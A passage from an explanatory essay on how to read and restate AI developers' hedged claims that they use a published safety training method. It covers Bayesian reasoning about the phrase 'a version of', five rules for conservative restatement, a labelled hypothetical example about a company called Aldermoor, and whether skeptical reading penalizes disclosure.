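The sentence raises the probability that the developer uses X in some form, from 0.70 to 0.95, but lowers the probability that it uses X as published, from 0.30 to 0.19. This developer usually says so plainly when it has used a method unchanged, so "a version of" suggests that it changed something.

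If the developer hedges everything, perhaps because its lawyers insist, it would write "We use a version of X" with probability 0.60 even if it used X as published. The products become 0.180, 0.240 and 0.015, and the probabilities after reading are about 0.41, 0.55 and 0.03, so the same sentence now makes it *more* likely that the developer uses X as published.

A hedge is more informative when its author sometimes makes claims without one. Readers can judge this by looking at how the same author describes other methods. OpenAI wrote without a hedge that it had used deliberative alignment to align its o-series models, so it doesn't hedge every claim of use. That makes the phrase "part of our safety stack" only slightly more informative about rule-based rewards, because the two posts appeared five months apart and different people may have approved them.

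If the person who wrote the developer's announcement copied the sentence from the paper, its repetition adds no evidence. A reader who applied the calculation a second time for the announcement would then mistakenly cut the probability that the developer uses X as published from 0.19 to 0.08.

The result is also only as reliable as the estimates. If the reader had started with a probability of 0.60 that the developer uses X as published and 0.20 for each of the others, the first calculation would have given 0.48 instead of 0.19. The exercise is mainly useful for finding which assumption a conclusion depends on. None of these figures measures how well X works in the released models.

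### Rules for a conservative restatement

A reader who wants to repeat a claim of use to others should keep the claim itself separate from any such estimate. Five rules cover most cases:

1. Name the speaker and the date. "OpenAI said in July 2024" can remain true after the company changes its methods, while "OpenAI uses" can become false without anyone noticing.
2. Keep the hedge, preferably in the developer's own words. Deversi and colleagues point out that an organization may be vague in order to convey that it is uncertain, and that more precise wording would then make readers too confident.
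3. Limit the claim to the models that the developer named. If it named only a family, name the family and don't add "all".
4. Leave experimental results with the experimental models. Put them in a separate sentence with its own subject, so that nobody can read a percentage as a measurement of the product.
5. List what is unknown about the method's form, the models, the stage, the amount and the effect.

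Under the fifth rule, "unknown" should mean that none of the developer's documents contain the answer, so checking only one is not enough. "Did not report" is also better than "refused to disclose" unless someone asked and the developer declined.

### One claim restated badly in both directions

A hypothetical company, Aldermoor, publishes a paper in March 2026 on a training method called paired refusals. The method cut a small research model's rate of harmful answers from 12% to 3% in the paper's experiments. In its announcement, the company writes, "A version of paired refusals is now part of how we train our Lumen models, including Lumen 3 Mini."

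A reader might restate the claim as "Aldermoor's Lumen models use paired refusals, which makes them 75% less likely to give harmful answers." The arithmetic is right, but the 75% applies to the research model. The sentence also omits "a version of", and its undated present tense will mislead people if Aldermoor later changes its training.

A suspicious reader would also be wrong to write, "Aldermoor won't say whether it really uses paired refusals, and there is no evidence that the method does anything." Aldermoor did say that it uses a version of the method, and it named a model. The experiment is evidence that the published method works, at least in a small model. "Won't say" implies that the company refused to answer a question that perhaps nobody asked.

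Skeptical readers can easily miss the second kind of mistake because it feels cautious, but "there is no evidence" is a strong claim that needs as much support as "75% less likely".

Following the five rules gives something like this:

In March 2026, Aldermoor said it had used a version of paired refusals in training its Lumen models, including Lumen 3 Mini. In its experiments, the published method cut a small research model's rate of harmful answers from 12% to 3%. Aldermoor did not report how its version differed from the published one, when in training or how much it used the method, or how the method affected any Lumen model.

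A one-sentence restatement could be: "Aldermoor said in March 2026 that it trains Lumen 3 Mini with a version of paired refusals, but it has not reported the effect on that model." A reader who thinks Aldermoor probably changed the method can say so in a separate sentence and give the reason.

### Whether skeptical reading punishes openness

Developers could object that this way of reading penalizes disclosure, because a company that publishes a hedged claim gets a list of everything it left out, which it could have avoided by publishing nothing.

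Careful readers should not think worse of the company that published than of one that said nothing. Suppose the developer in the first calculation would say nothing about X with probability 0.20 if it used X as published, 0.35 if it used a changed or minor form, and 0.94 if it didn't use X. The probability that it uses X in some form would then be about 0.41 after silence, compared with 0.95 after the hedged sentence. In Grossman's argument, too, silence counts against a seller more than vagueness does, because buyers assume that an unlabeled box is empty.

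The objection is stronger as a description of public criticism, because critics need a sentence to criticize and so write about companies that publish. Demands for precision can also reduce disclosure. In the other version of the Munich experiment, senders had to give the exact number or stay silent, and they disclosed something in 51.5% of rounds, compared with 75% when they could give a range.

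However, receivers were not worse informed. Their average error was slightly smaller when senders had to be exact, though chance could easily explain the difference. The difference was clearer, at about 0.16 points, when Deversi and colleagues counted only rounds in which senders behaved as the theory predicts. Requiring exact messages mainly helped receivers who took vague messages at face value, reducing their average error by about 0.25 points. Sophisticated receivers did about as well either way.

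Readers can reduce the unfairness by asking the same questions about companies that publish nothing, and by giving credit for specific statements, especially unflattering ones. For example, Anthropic's disclosure that it trained two Claude models on imitations of its blackmail test should increase readers' trust in its other statements about training.

Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main tester of consumer products, gives each product an exact grade and a broader label such as "very good". Deversi and colleagues explain that companies may advertise the label only if they also give the grade. It seems fair to ask something similar of AI developers. They could keep writing "a version of" and "inspired by", as long as they explain nearby what they kept and what they changed. Google did roughly this with its "loosely inspired" recipe for safety data.
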